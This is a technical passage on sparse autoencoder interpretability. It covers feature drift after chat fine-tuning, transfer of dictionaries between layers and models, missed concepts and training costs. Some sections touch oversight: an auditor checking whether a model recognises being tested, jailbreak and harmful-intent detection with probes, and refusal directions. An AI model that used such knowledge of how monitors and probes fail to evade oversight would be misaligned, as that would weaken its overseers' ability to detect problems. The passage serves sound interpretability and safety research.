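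In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested more models and layers. They trained TopK SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. Switching from general text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

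Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, but often with different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67 of them.

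They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts are active instead of creating new ones, and they call this feature drift. The reconstruction results alone do not establish this conclusion, because the rotated example also produces a different code with a good reconstruction, and there the concepts have moved to new directions.

Their study of refusals gives stronger evidence that at least some features took on a new role. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that fired much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 features appeared on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's list strongly affected whether the chat model refused a request, much more than one built from the base model's list did. A label based only on the base model's activations could easily leave out a feature's role in refusals.

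### The same site with different text

The text an SAE is applied to can matter more than the model. Kissane and colleagues had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions, then tested two SAEs on the answers, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. The base model's SAE raised the loss by 0.33 nats and the chat model's raised it by 0.30. Both raised it far less on the Pile, the dataset they were trained on.

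The group's follow-up, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, changed the training data and kept the model and site fixed. The researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same width, settings and number of tokens. They used the Pile for one and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Increase in loss (nats) | Explained variance |
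|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.39 | 81% |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 0.62 | 74% |

Explained variance drops by only about six percentage points, but the difference is much larger for one important concept. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, and tried to rebuild it from a few features of each SAE. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the conversation SAE. The conversation SAE's most relevant features fired at the end of harmful requests, while one of the Pile SAE's top three fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

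Their explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so using one of a dictionary's 32,768 features for them would help little in training. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations even reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The result comes from one small model and one SAE for each combination of model and text. Dictionaries trained from different seeds share only some of their features, so part of the difference between individual features could be due to chance.

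A useful feature's label can also hold for only some kinds of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. These features transferred inconsistently to datasets from other domains. Within a single domain, simple classifiers trained directly on the residual stream did better than the SAE features.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems. Dorrell derives conditions that an optimal dictionary's features must meet on a given dataset. For example, no feature can fire only when some other feature is active, because absorption would then lower the sparsity penalty. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet these conditions on their training data but fail them more often as the test data becomes less like it. If one feature fires only when another does,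 the dictionary may therefore not suit the text.

### Testing a borrowed dictionary

Before using a dictionary at a new site, a researcher should correct the average and the scale of the activations, then run the same text through the original site and the new one. If the texts differed, the researcher couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the site or the text.

The next step is to measure loss recovered at both sites, along with the increase in loss in nats. The best comparison is with an SAE trained at the new site. If none exists, even a small SAE trained on relatively few tokens is a more demanding baseline than replacing the activations with zeros. The researcher should report results with and without the first token's activation and other unusually long activation vectors.

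A large rise in L0, such as the one from 60 to 219 on Gemma, suggests that features are firing on overlap or that the SAE needs many poorly fitting features to describe each vector. A large fall suggests that the encoder is missing concepts. A TopK SAE has a fixed L0, so neither change will appear and the researcher has to rely on the reconstruction error and on how often each feature fires.

The firing rates of individual features are more informative than the average rate. A feature that is active at the original site but never fires on 10 million tokens at the new one is dead there. We can't tell from this whether the model has erased the concept or now represents it in a direction the feature cannot detect. Features that start firing on a large share of tokens at the new site are also unreliable evidence about their concepts, because a shift in the average activation can cause this.

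A dictionary can pass all these checks and still have the wrong labels, as in the 120-degree example, where loss recovered is 1, L0 is unchanged and no feature is dead. Comparing which tokens each feature fires on at the two sites is a quick way to catch this. In the example, if each token contains only one of the three concepts, feature 1 never fires on the same token at both sites. In a real model, a low overlap is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove the label is wrong, because a later layer may detect the same concept on a different token.

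The last step is to relabel a random sample of features. Someone who has not seen the old labels should write new ones from examples of both weak and strong activations at the new site. An old label passes if it predicts activations on fresh text at that site about as well as the new label does. If 80 out of 100 sampled labels pass, the true share for the whole dictionary is probably between about 71% and 87%. Roughly one label in five is still wrong, and the sample does not show which of the untested labels are wrong, so any feature that matters to a claim needs its own test at the new site.

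## What one dictionary leaves unexplained

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chat model recognises when someone is testing it. The auditor has one dictionary, trained on the residual stream at the middle layer, and searches its labels for anything about tests of AI systems. Nothing turns up. The model may have no such concept, but at least four other explanations fit the same result:

- The dictionary is too small to have a feature for the concept.
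- The concept is in the activations at that layer, but in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
- The model represents the concept at another layer.
- Several layers each hold part of it.

A bad label can also hide a feature, so the auditor should search by activation first. Templeton and colleagues ran a prompt that named the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had a model explain each one. A person then judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

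### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in a 34-million-feature dictionary for the model, researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Frequency seems to be the main reason a dictionary includes some concepts and not others. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so it had an even chance of including a concept mentioned slightly less than once per 12 million tokens.

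By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly 50 million working features to represent a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens. If 65% of its features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need over 140 million features in total.

The rule comes from concepts named by a single word, so the auditor can't apply it directly to "this conversation is a test", which people express in many ways. It also leaves open whether the SAE's training text matters more than the model's training text, because the two were very similar for Claude 3 Sonnet. The refusal experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat suggests that the SAE's training text matters a great deal, so more relevant text is worth trying before a much wider dictionary.

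A concept can be present in the code without having its own feature. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state together identify New York City. Features for exams and for AI models might identify a test in the same way. To check, the auditor could train a classifier on the whole code, using conversations already labelled as tests or ordinary use.

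### What the reconstruction error contains

The concept may instead be in the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, which the code leaves out entirely. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation, and split the error into two parts:

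$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

A missing feature would mostly add to the linear part of the error. Suppose all the concept directions are perpendicular and the SAE reconstructs every concept except one, which lies along the unit vector $v$. The error is then $(v \cdot x)\,v$, which is a linear function of the activation $x$.

Interference causes a different kind of error. In the example with three concepts in two dimensions, the SAE reconstructs $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ perfectly but returns $d_1 + d_2$ at half its length. This error is nonlinear, because a linear function that is zero at $d_1$ and $d_2$ is also zero at their sum. Adding features for new concepts would not help, because the dictionary already contains all three.

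Engels and colleagues found that the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Small and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with a similar L0 had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activations' variance. If that pattern continues, widening the dictionary will recover some missing concepts but leave part of the activations unexplained at any width.

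The split does not cleanly separate missing concepts from other errors. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the SAE for the nonlinear error left 59%. Features from the linear part were only about five percentage points more interpretable than those from the nonlinear part. An auditor also can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise, because both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

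Searching for better feature activations than the encoder's, while keeping the decoder fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Dictionaries from the preceding layer and blocks explained up to about 10% of the error left by the dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

A dictionary can have high explained variance and still miss a lot, as the Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries did. A more direct check is to train one classifier for the concept on the raw activation and another on the reconstruction. If only the first works, the dictionary has discarded information the auditor needs.

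### Half a signal in each of two layers

A dictionary can also reconstruct its own site perfectly and still miss a concept that the model completes later. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 5 and 6 both write along the same direction $v$, which nothing has used before, and later layers read the total:

| Subject of the text | Layer 5 adds | Layer 6 adds | Total after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
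| School exams | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary software | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A feature along $v$ in a dictionary for layer 5's MLP output would fire equally on school exams and tests of AI models, so it might be labeled "exams". The corresponding feature for layer 6 would fire on ordinary software and tests of AI models, and might be labeled "software". Tests of AI models stand out only when the layers' outputs along $v$ are added together.

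This is the simplest form of cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on the residual stream after layer 6 could learn a feature for the whole concept, but the stream after layer 5 would contain only the first half.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explain why a model might split a concept this way. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel. If a calculation needs fewer steps than the model has layers, little in training favours keeping each step in one layer.

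It is hard to show that several layers build a feature together in a real model. Lindsey and colleagues used crosscoders, dictionaries that cover several sites at once, and found that many features grow gradually over several layers. But they point out that one layer could also produce a complete feature that the next amplifies. In both cases, the feature's strength in the residual stream could be 0.5 after one layer and 1 after the next.

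A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by removing layer 5's contribution along $v$. If layer 6 still adds 0.5, the layers are working in parallel. If layer 6 adds nothing, it was amplifying what layer 5 wrote.

### Representation and computation

Even after finding the feature, the auditor would not know how the model produced the concept or whether the model uses it. If a feature for AI tests is active in the middle layer, the concept could come from the block just before that layer or from a much earlier one.

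To separate new features from old ones, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. The features fell into three groups: those present only before the block, those present in both places, and those present only in the output. The block had newly computed the features in the last group. One of these fired on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind. A dictionary trained only on the output could have found the general feature, but not the features the block used to compute it.

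Whether later layers use a feature requires an experiment on the rest of the model. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and compared the model's scores for "sad" and "happy" as the next word. They estimated each feature's contribution by its attribution:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\big(\text{score}_{\text{sad}} - \text{score}_{\text{happy}}\big).$$

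The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the difference in scores responds to a small change in the activation. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit of its direction raises the difference by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. The two features with the largest attributions were one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness.

Attribution is only a linear estimate of the effect of removing a feature. To measure the full effect, the team also set each active feature to zero and ran the model again, which requires a separate run for every feature at every token. The two measures had a correlation of 0.8, so attribution works well for choosing which features to test.

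Both measures apply to one prompt and one pair of possible answers, so a feature with no effect on "sad" could matter for a different sentence. A feature for lying also doesn't show that the model lies. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

### Detecting harmful requests

A 2025 experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much these omissions can matter. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the features with a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in the raw activations from labelled examples. Both used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

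The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals). Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks, as well as harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as repeating it in capital letters. The researchers expected a few well-chosen features to do better than the probe on these new prompts, because the probe could more easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

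A single feature could not fit even the training prompts well. Around 20 features together fit them well and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on prompts from different datasets. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one:

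| | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Different datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss from using the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Loss from using the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The probe would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order on the different datasets when using the original SAE's reconstruction, compared with about one in 1,000 when using the raw activations. The SAE had evidently discarded information about harmful intent, but a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed it.

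This is close to the auditor's situation. No single SAE feature captured harmful intent well, although a probe on the activations at the same site distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues note that the probe may combine many concepts, in which case even a good SAE could lack a single feature for harmful intent. They could not tell whether this was the cause or whether the SAE had failed to learn the right features.

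Other tasks gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise the finding that classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on the raw activations, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. They point out that the reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. A sparse code could still make a concept easier to learn from few examples, but these tests showed no consistent advantage of that kind.

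### Steering towards a known concept

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) compared SAE features with other steering methods, and both prompting and fine-tuning scored higher. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that never mentioned the concept got 0 even if it was fluent and followed the instruction.

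Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were part of the cause. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. After filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each.

On several forums, these features scored about as well as *AxBench*'s result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the poor ones in *AxBench*. Better selection and labelling therefore seem to explain much of the improvement. Prompting still scored higher overall, despite the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

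The two results are compatible because a dictionary can contain many features that steer the model as their labels suggest and still lack a good feature for a concept someone chose in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so they measured the features that do steer this way, while the auditor's problem is the lack of a good feature for a chosen concept.

### Searching for unknown concepts

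Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. Anyone who can name a concept can usually collect examples and train a probe, or ask the model to include it. An SAE is more useful when the researcher does not know what to look for, because it supplies a long list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues cite work that used SAE features to find which concepts predict how many readers engage with a news headline.

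The Google DeepMind experiment included a small success of this kind. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the correction, so its near-perfect score depended partly on what the researchers had learned from the SAE.

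Even this advantage is disputed, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an SAE could identify such accidental patterns about as well. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method is to run an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages that activate it most strongly.

Because the auditor already has a concept in mind, it is better to start with labelled conversations and a probe on the raw activations, preferably at several layers. The dictionary can then help explain what the probe detects. If the dictionary's strongest features concern question marks or exam formatting, the probe may have learned what tests look like without showing that the model recognises them as tests.

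## The cost of a dictionary for every site, and ways to lower it

One dictionary can miss concepts that the model represents elsewhere, so an obvious remedy is to train one at every site. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, that researchers typically train a separate SAE for each layer, and that the expense can restrict them to some layers or models. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because the cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry.

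### A budget for Llama-3-8B

Meta's Llama-3-8B is an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Suppose a team wants a separate dictionary of 131,072 features for each of three sites in every layer: the joined outputs of the attention heads, the MLP output and the residual stream. Vectors at all three sites have 4,096 entries. The team needs 96 SAEs and trains each one once, on 4 billion tokens.

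Each SAE has 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion, so the 96 SAEs together have 103 billion, almost 13 times as many as the model they explain. A common rule puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. One SAE then needs

$$6 \times (1.07 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{19}$$

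operations. Collecting the activations takes only a forward pass through Llama, at two operations per parameter per token.

| Item | Assumption | One site | All 96 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | Encoder and decoder, without offsets | 1.07 billion | 103 billion |
| Running the model | 2 operations per model parameter per token | Up to 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the SAEs | 6 operations per SAE parameter per token | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
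| Storing activations | 2 bytes per number | 33 TB | 3.1 PB |
| Text to read for labels | 20 examples of 32 tokens per feature | 84 million tokens | 8.1 billion tokens |

A single pass through the model produces the vectors at all 96 sites, so collecting them all takes the same compute as collecting them at one site near the end of the network. If the team shares that pass among the SAEs, it adds less than 3% to the training compute. Rerunning the whole model for each SAE would take more than twice as much compute as the training itself.

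The training figure is high for some designs because it assumes that every feature takes part in every calculation. In a TopK SAE, only the encoder's forward pass has to use all the features, so software that skips the inactive ones elsewhere could in principle cut the operations to a sixth.

We can convert operations into time using a measurement from Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues processed one batch for an SAE with 131,000 features in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, with batches of 4,096 vectors, 4 billion tokens would take about 12 hours per SAE, and the 96 SAEs would take about seven weeks on the same eight chips.

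### Storing activations or computing them again

Many laboratories can run eight chips for seven weeks, but storing 3.1 petabytes is harder, and even that is a modest estimate. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes and mostly used 8 billion tokens, which took about 100 TiB for a single site in Gemma 2 9B. The same choices would quadruple the Llama figure to 12.6 PB.

A team could avoid storing activations by running the model again whenever it needed them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expect storage to be the better choice in general, but not for a team that has too little disk space, has slow disks or has already fixed its list of settings.

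A team with fixed settings can run the model once, train all its SAEs side by side and discard each batch of activations after use. This takes a lot of memory instead of a lot of disk space. Training with the Adam optimiser normally requires storing four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is 17 GB for one SAE and 1.6 TB for all 96.

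Stored activations also have to reach the chips quickly. An SAE is so shallow that each training step is short, and each token is a vector of thousands of numbers. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues therefore shared one stream of data among several training jobs at the same site, such as those for SAEs with different sparsities. Jobs that fell behind could request the batches they had missed, although different SAEs were no longer always trained on the same data in the same order.

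### Widths, sparsities and labels

The estimate covers one width and one sparsity level per site, but the team does not know the right L0 in advance. Training five sparsity levels would raise the training compute to 1.2 × 10²² operations. Storage would stay the same, because all five could use the same activations.

Adding narrower dictionaries takes fairly little compute. Three more at each site, with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features, would together take seven-eighths as much as the original one if each of the four used 4 billion tokens. Wider dictionaries need much more. Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion tokens for their SAEs with about a million features. One such SAE on Llama would have eight times the parameters and four times the tokens of an SAE in the budget, so it would take 32 times the compute, or a third of the total for all 96 sites.

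This helps explain why even large collections have wide dictionaries at only a few sites. Gemma Scope has million-feature SAEs at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues provide them only for the residual stream, at four layers per model. They also train extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0 in each group of dictionaries at those four layers.

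Labelling the features is separate work, and more efficient training doesn't reduce it. The 96 dictionaries have 12.6 million features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 210,000 hours to label them all, which is more than a century of full-time work.

Automated labelling is much cheaper but not free. For *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues gave the model that wrote the explanations 20 passages of 32 tokens per feature. On the Llama budget, the same amount per feature would come to 8.1 billion tokens, about twice the number used to train each dictionary. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, reading them would cost about $8,000, and instructions, written explanations and scoring would add to this. Ghilardi and colleagues evaluated only 64 features per SAE, mainly because of the cost.

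The team has to repeat most of this work when the model changes. A new version of Llama produces different activations, so even if the team keeps its settings, it has to collect activations again, retrain or at least test the dictionaries, and check the labels.

### The cost of published suites

Real suites are much larger than the Llama budget. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting all the sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) of activations.

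The compute reported for Gemma Scope can be used to check the rule of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Applying the rule to the sites, widths and token counts in Gemma Scope gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations for one sparsity level. With five levels, the total is a little under 20% of GPT-3's compute, close to the reported figure. The Llama budget, at 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, is less than 1% of GPT-3's compute, but it would be ten times larger with five sparsity levels and 8 billion tokens per SAE.

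Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, required storing about 110 PB of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team. That is about 35 times the storage and ten times the parameters in the Llama budget. The suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base and a chat version. It has at least 12 SAEs for every layer of each version, covering three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels. The totals also include transcoders and dictionaries that cover several layers at once, which take much more compute to train than single-layer ones.

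A researcher who can choose which model to study may not need to train any dictionaries. Llama Scope, for example, already provides them for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have the same length as those in the budget.

### Starting from a neighbouring layer

A team that must train its own dictionaries can reuse some of the training from one layer at an adjacent layer. In the layer-by-layer tests on Pythia-160M, dictionaries worked only partially at layers they weren't trained on, but Ghilardi and colleagues also tried training them further. They copied the weights of an SAE trained on a billion tokens to the layer before or after its own, then continued training on the new layer's activations for up to 500 million tokens.

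On average, these warm-started SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained from scratch, or better, after only 100 million tokens at the new layer. The results for individual layers were less even. Ghilardi and colleagues measured progress with

$$\frac{S_{\text{warm}} - S_{\text{borrowed}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{borrowed}}},$$

where $S$ is loss recovered at the new layer. The score is 0 if further training brings no improvement over the borrowed SAE, and 1 if the warm-started SAE catches up with one trained there from scratch.

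After 500 million tokens, only 2 of the 11 layers reached a score of 1 in each direction, although most scored above 0.9. The lowest scores, below 0.5, came from copying between layers 5 and 6. The borrowed SAEs were already nearly as good there and had little left to gain, so these low scores are not alarming. Copying from layer 5 back to layer 4, or from layer 7 back to layer 6, closed just over 80% of the gap.

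The saving depends on how many layers still need an SAE from scratch. In the proposed scheme, half of them do. If the other half need a fraction $r$ of the usual tokens, the total saving is

$$\tfrac12(1-r).$$

The saving is 45% with 100 million tokens per warm-started SAE and 25% with 500 million. The paper also claims savings of 42% for copying forward and 46% for copying backward. By this formula, a 46% saving would require only 80 million tokens, fewer than at the first checkpoint Ghilardi and colleagues tested, so 25% to 45% is a safer range for planning.

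The comparison also slightly favours the warm-started SAEs. Their weights were trained on 1.1 to 1.5 billion tokens across two layers, while the SAEs trained from scratch saw one billion. Some of the apparent improvement could come from the extra training.

More seriously, many features hardly change. For example, feature 949 in the layer 8 dictionary kept similar top activations after the researchers copied it to layers 7 and 9. Human raters found no significant difference in interpretability, based on 32 features from each SAE. But Ghilardi and colleagues warn that exact copies may prevent an SAE from learning features specific to its new layer. They also advise caution at the last layer, where the similarity between warm-started features and those trained from scratch dropped sharply.

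Warm starts can also make comparisons between layers misleading. If two dictionaries share a feature, the model may represent the same concept at both layers, or the second dictionary may have kept the feature from its starting weights because it was good enough. A researcher who wants to know how concepts change through the network should train at least some of the dictionaries independently.

The saving for Llama is smaller than the headline percentage because the experiment covered only the residual stream, one of the three sites in each layer. Warm-starting 16 of the 32 residual-stream SAEs, with a tenth of the usual tokens for each, would reduce the total training tokens for all 96 sites by 15%.

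### One dictionary for a group of layers

*Group-SAE* trains a single dictionary for several neighbouring layers. Ghilardi and colleagues first measure the average angle between the residual-stream activations of every pair of layers. They start with each layer in its own group, then repeatedly merge the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the largest of these angles between a layer in one and a layer in the other.

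The number of groups is the smallest that keeps the largest angle within each group, averaged over the groups, below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a half-turn. This limit is 36 degrees, or a cosine similarity of about 0.81. Two vectors of equal length at that angle have a squared difference of 38% of the squared length of either one, so the layers in one group can still differ considerably.

For each training token, the SAE receives the activation from a randomly selected layer in its group. Its total remains a billion tokens, so each layer in a group of three supplies about a third of a billion. If $A$ is the cost of collecting activations, $T$ the cost of training one SAE, $L$ the number of layers and $G$ the number of groups, the saving is

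$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}.$$

Grouping reduces the number of training runs but not the compute needed to run the model. The compute saving was 42.5% for Pythia-160M with six groups, 53.3% for Pythia-410M with nine and 53.7% for Pythia-1B with six.

Compared with a full-size SAE for every layer, the grouped SAEs left about 1.5 percentage points more variance unexplained. They also increased the model's loss by about 0.6 percentage points more. For a fairer comparison, Ghilardi and colleagues gave other methods the same training compute. Each cell below lists the unexplained variance, followed by the relative increase in loss:

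| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups based on angles | 10.8%, 6.0% | 13.8%, 5.9% | 18.2%, 6.4% |
| Groups of nearly equal size | 11.4%, 5.4% | 14.5%, 6.0% | 18.9%, 6.6% |
| A smaller SAE for every layer | 11.5%, 7.4% | 14.6%, 7.1% | 18.8%, 8.1% |

Both kinds of grouping damaged the model's predictions less than the smaller SAEs did. Measuring angles mattered less, since it lowered the unexplained variance only slightly in all three models, and equal-sized groups increased the loss less on Pythia-160M. A team without time to measure angles could therefore start with equal-sized groups of all the layers except the last, which needs its own SAE.

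Unlike warm starts, grouping layers also reduces the number of features to label, but the labels need more checking. Ghilardi and colleagues found that individual features usually activated most strongly at one layer and more weakly at its neighbours. An explanation based on examples from the strongest layer may not fit the weaker activations, so a claim about another layer in the group should be tested at that layer.

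The experiments used TopK SAEs with one ratio of width to vector length, on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Adjacent layers tend to be more similar in larger models, so Llama might need fewer groups relative to its number of layers, but this is an extrapolation. If 16 dictionaries could replace the 32 for the residual stream, the full set of dictionaries for Llama would shrink by about 17%.

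### From a base model to its chat version

Fine-tuning saves the most for a team that already has a suite of SAEs for the base model. McDougall and colleagues made all their chat-model SAEs by fine-tuning base-model SAEs on conversations. They report faster convergence and more stable sparsity, but don't say how much fine-tuning saved.

In the Mistral experiment by Kissane and colleagues, fine-tuning used only 1/160 as many tokens as the original training. If the same proportion were enough for Llama, updating all 96 dictionaries would take 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than training a single one from scratch. If fine-tuning needed a tenth of the original tokens, a more cautious assumption, updating them all would take 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

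McDougall and colleagues used this approach on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. It is less promising if fine-tuning has changed the model a lot, as in the first Gemma models. A team could check for this problem with a small pilot at one layer before committing to the whole suite.

Researchers can also compare the base and chat dictionaries feature by feature, because each feature keeps its position in the list, though its meaning may change. Fine-tuning adds no features, so the dictionary can represent a new concept only by changing an existing feature or using a dead one. The conversations also have to contain the behaviour of interest, as the refusal experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat showed.

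### From a small model to a larger one

Chen and colleagues need two affine maps to reuse an SAE in a model of a different size. One converts the large model's residual stream into the small model's coordinates, and the other converts it back. They train each map to predict one model's activations from the other's on the same text, with a penalty if a vector changes after passing through both maps.

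If the downward map is $P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow$ and the upward map is $P_\uparrow x + b_\uparrow$, a small-model SAE can process a large-model activation in three steps: map it down, encode and decode it, then map the reconstruction up. Because both maps are affine, the three steps are equivalent to a single SAE for the large model, with

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}},$$

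$$W'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow.$$

This SAE performs poorly without further training. Unexplained variance rose from 17% on Pythia-70M to 52% on Pythia-160M, and from 21% on Gemma 2 2B to 42% on Gemma 2 9B. One reason is that the transferred features can read and write only as many independent directions as the small model has dimensions. For the Pythia pair, that is 512 of the large model's 768, so the SAE cannot detect a concept that lies entirely in the remaining 256.

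It works better as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M with 30% to 50% fewer operations than from a random start, even after counting the compute for the maps. The maps take little compute to train because they have about 0.8 million weights, compared with 50 million in a 32,768-feature SAE for Pythia-160M, and they need far fewer training tokens.

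That saving assumes the small model's SAE already exists. With the same number of features, training an SAE for Pythia-70M takes about two-thirds as much compute as training one for Pythia-160M. A team that needs only the larger model's SAE would therefore use 17% to 37% more compute by training the small one first than by training the larger one directly. If the team needs both, stitching saves 18% to 30% of the combined compute.

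The method is also less useful for small dictionaries, where the maps can take more compute than they save. Its advantage seems to shrink as compute increases. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of reconstruction error against compute for Pythia and GPT-2, and for both models the error fell more slowly from the stitched start. They describe these fits as approximate, so the curves cannot show where the advantage would disappear.

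The new SAE also inherits dead features. Chen and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss that revives them to make the operations easier to count. They suggest that restoring it might solve the problem but did not test this.

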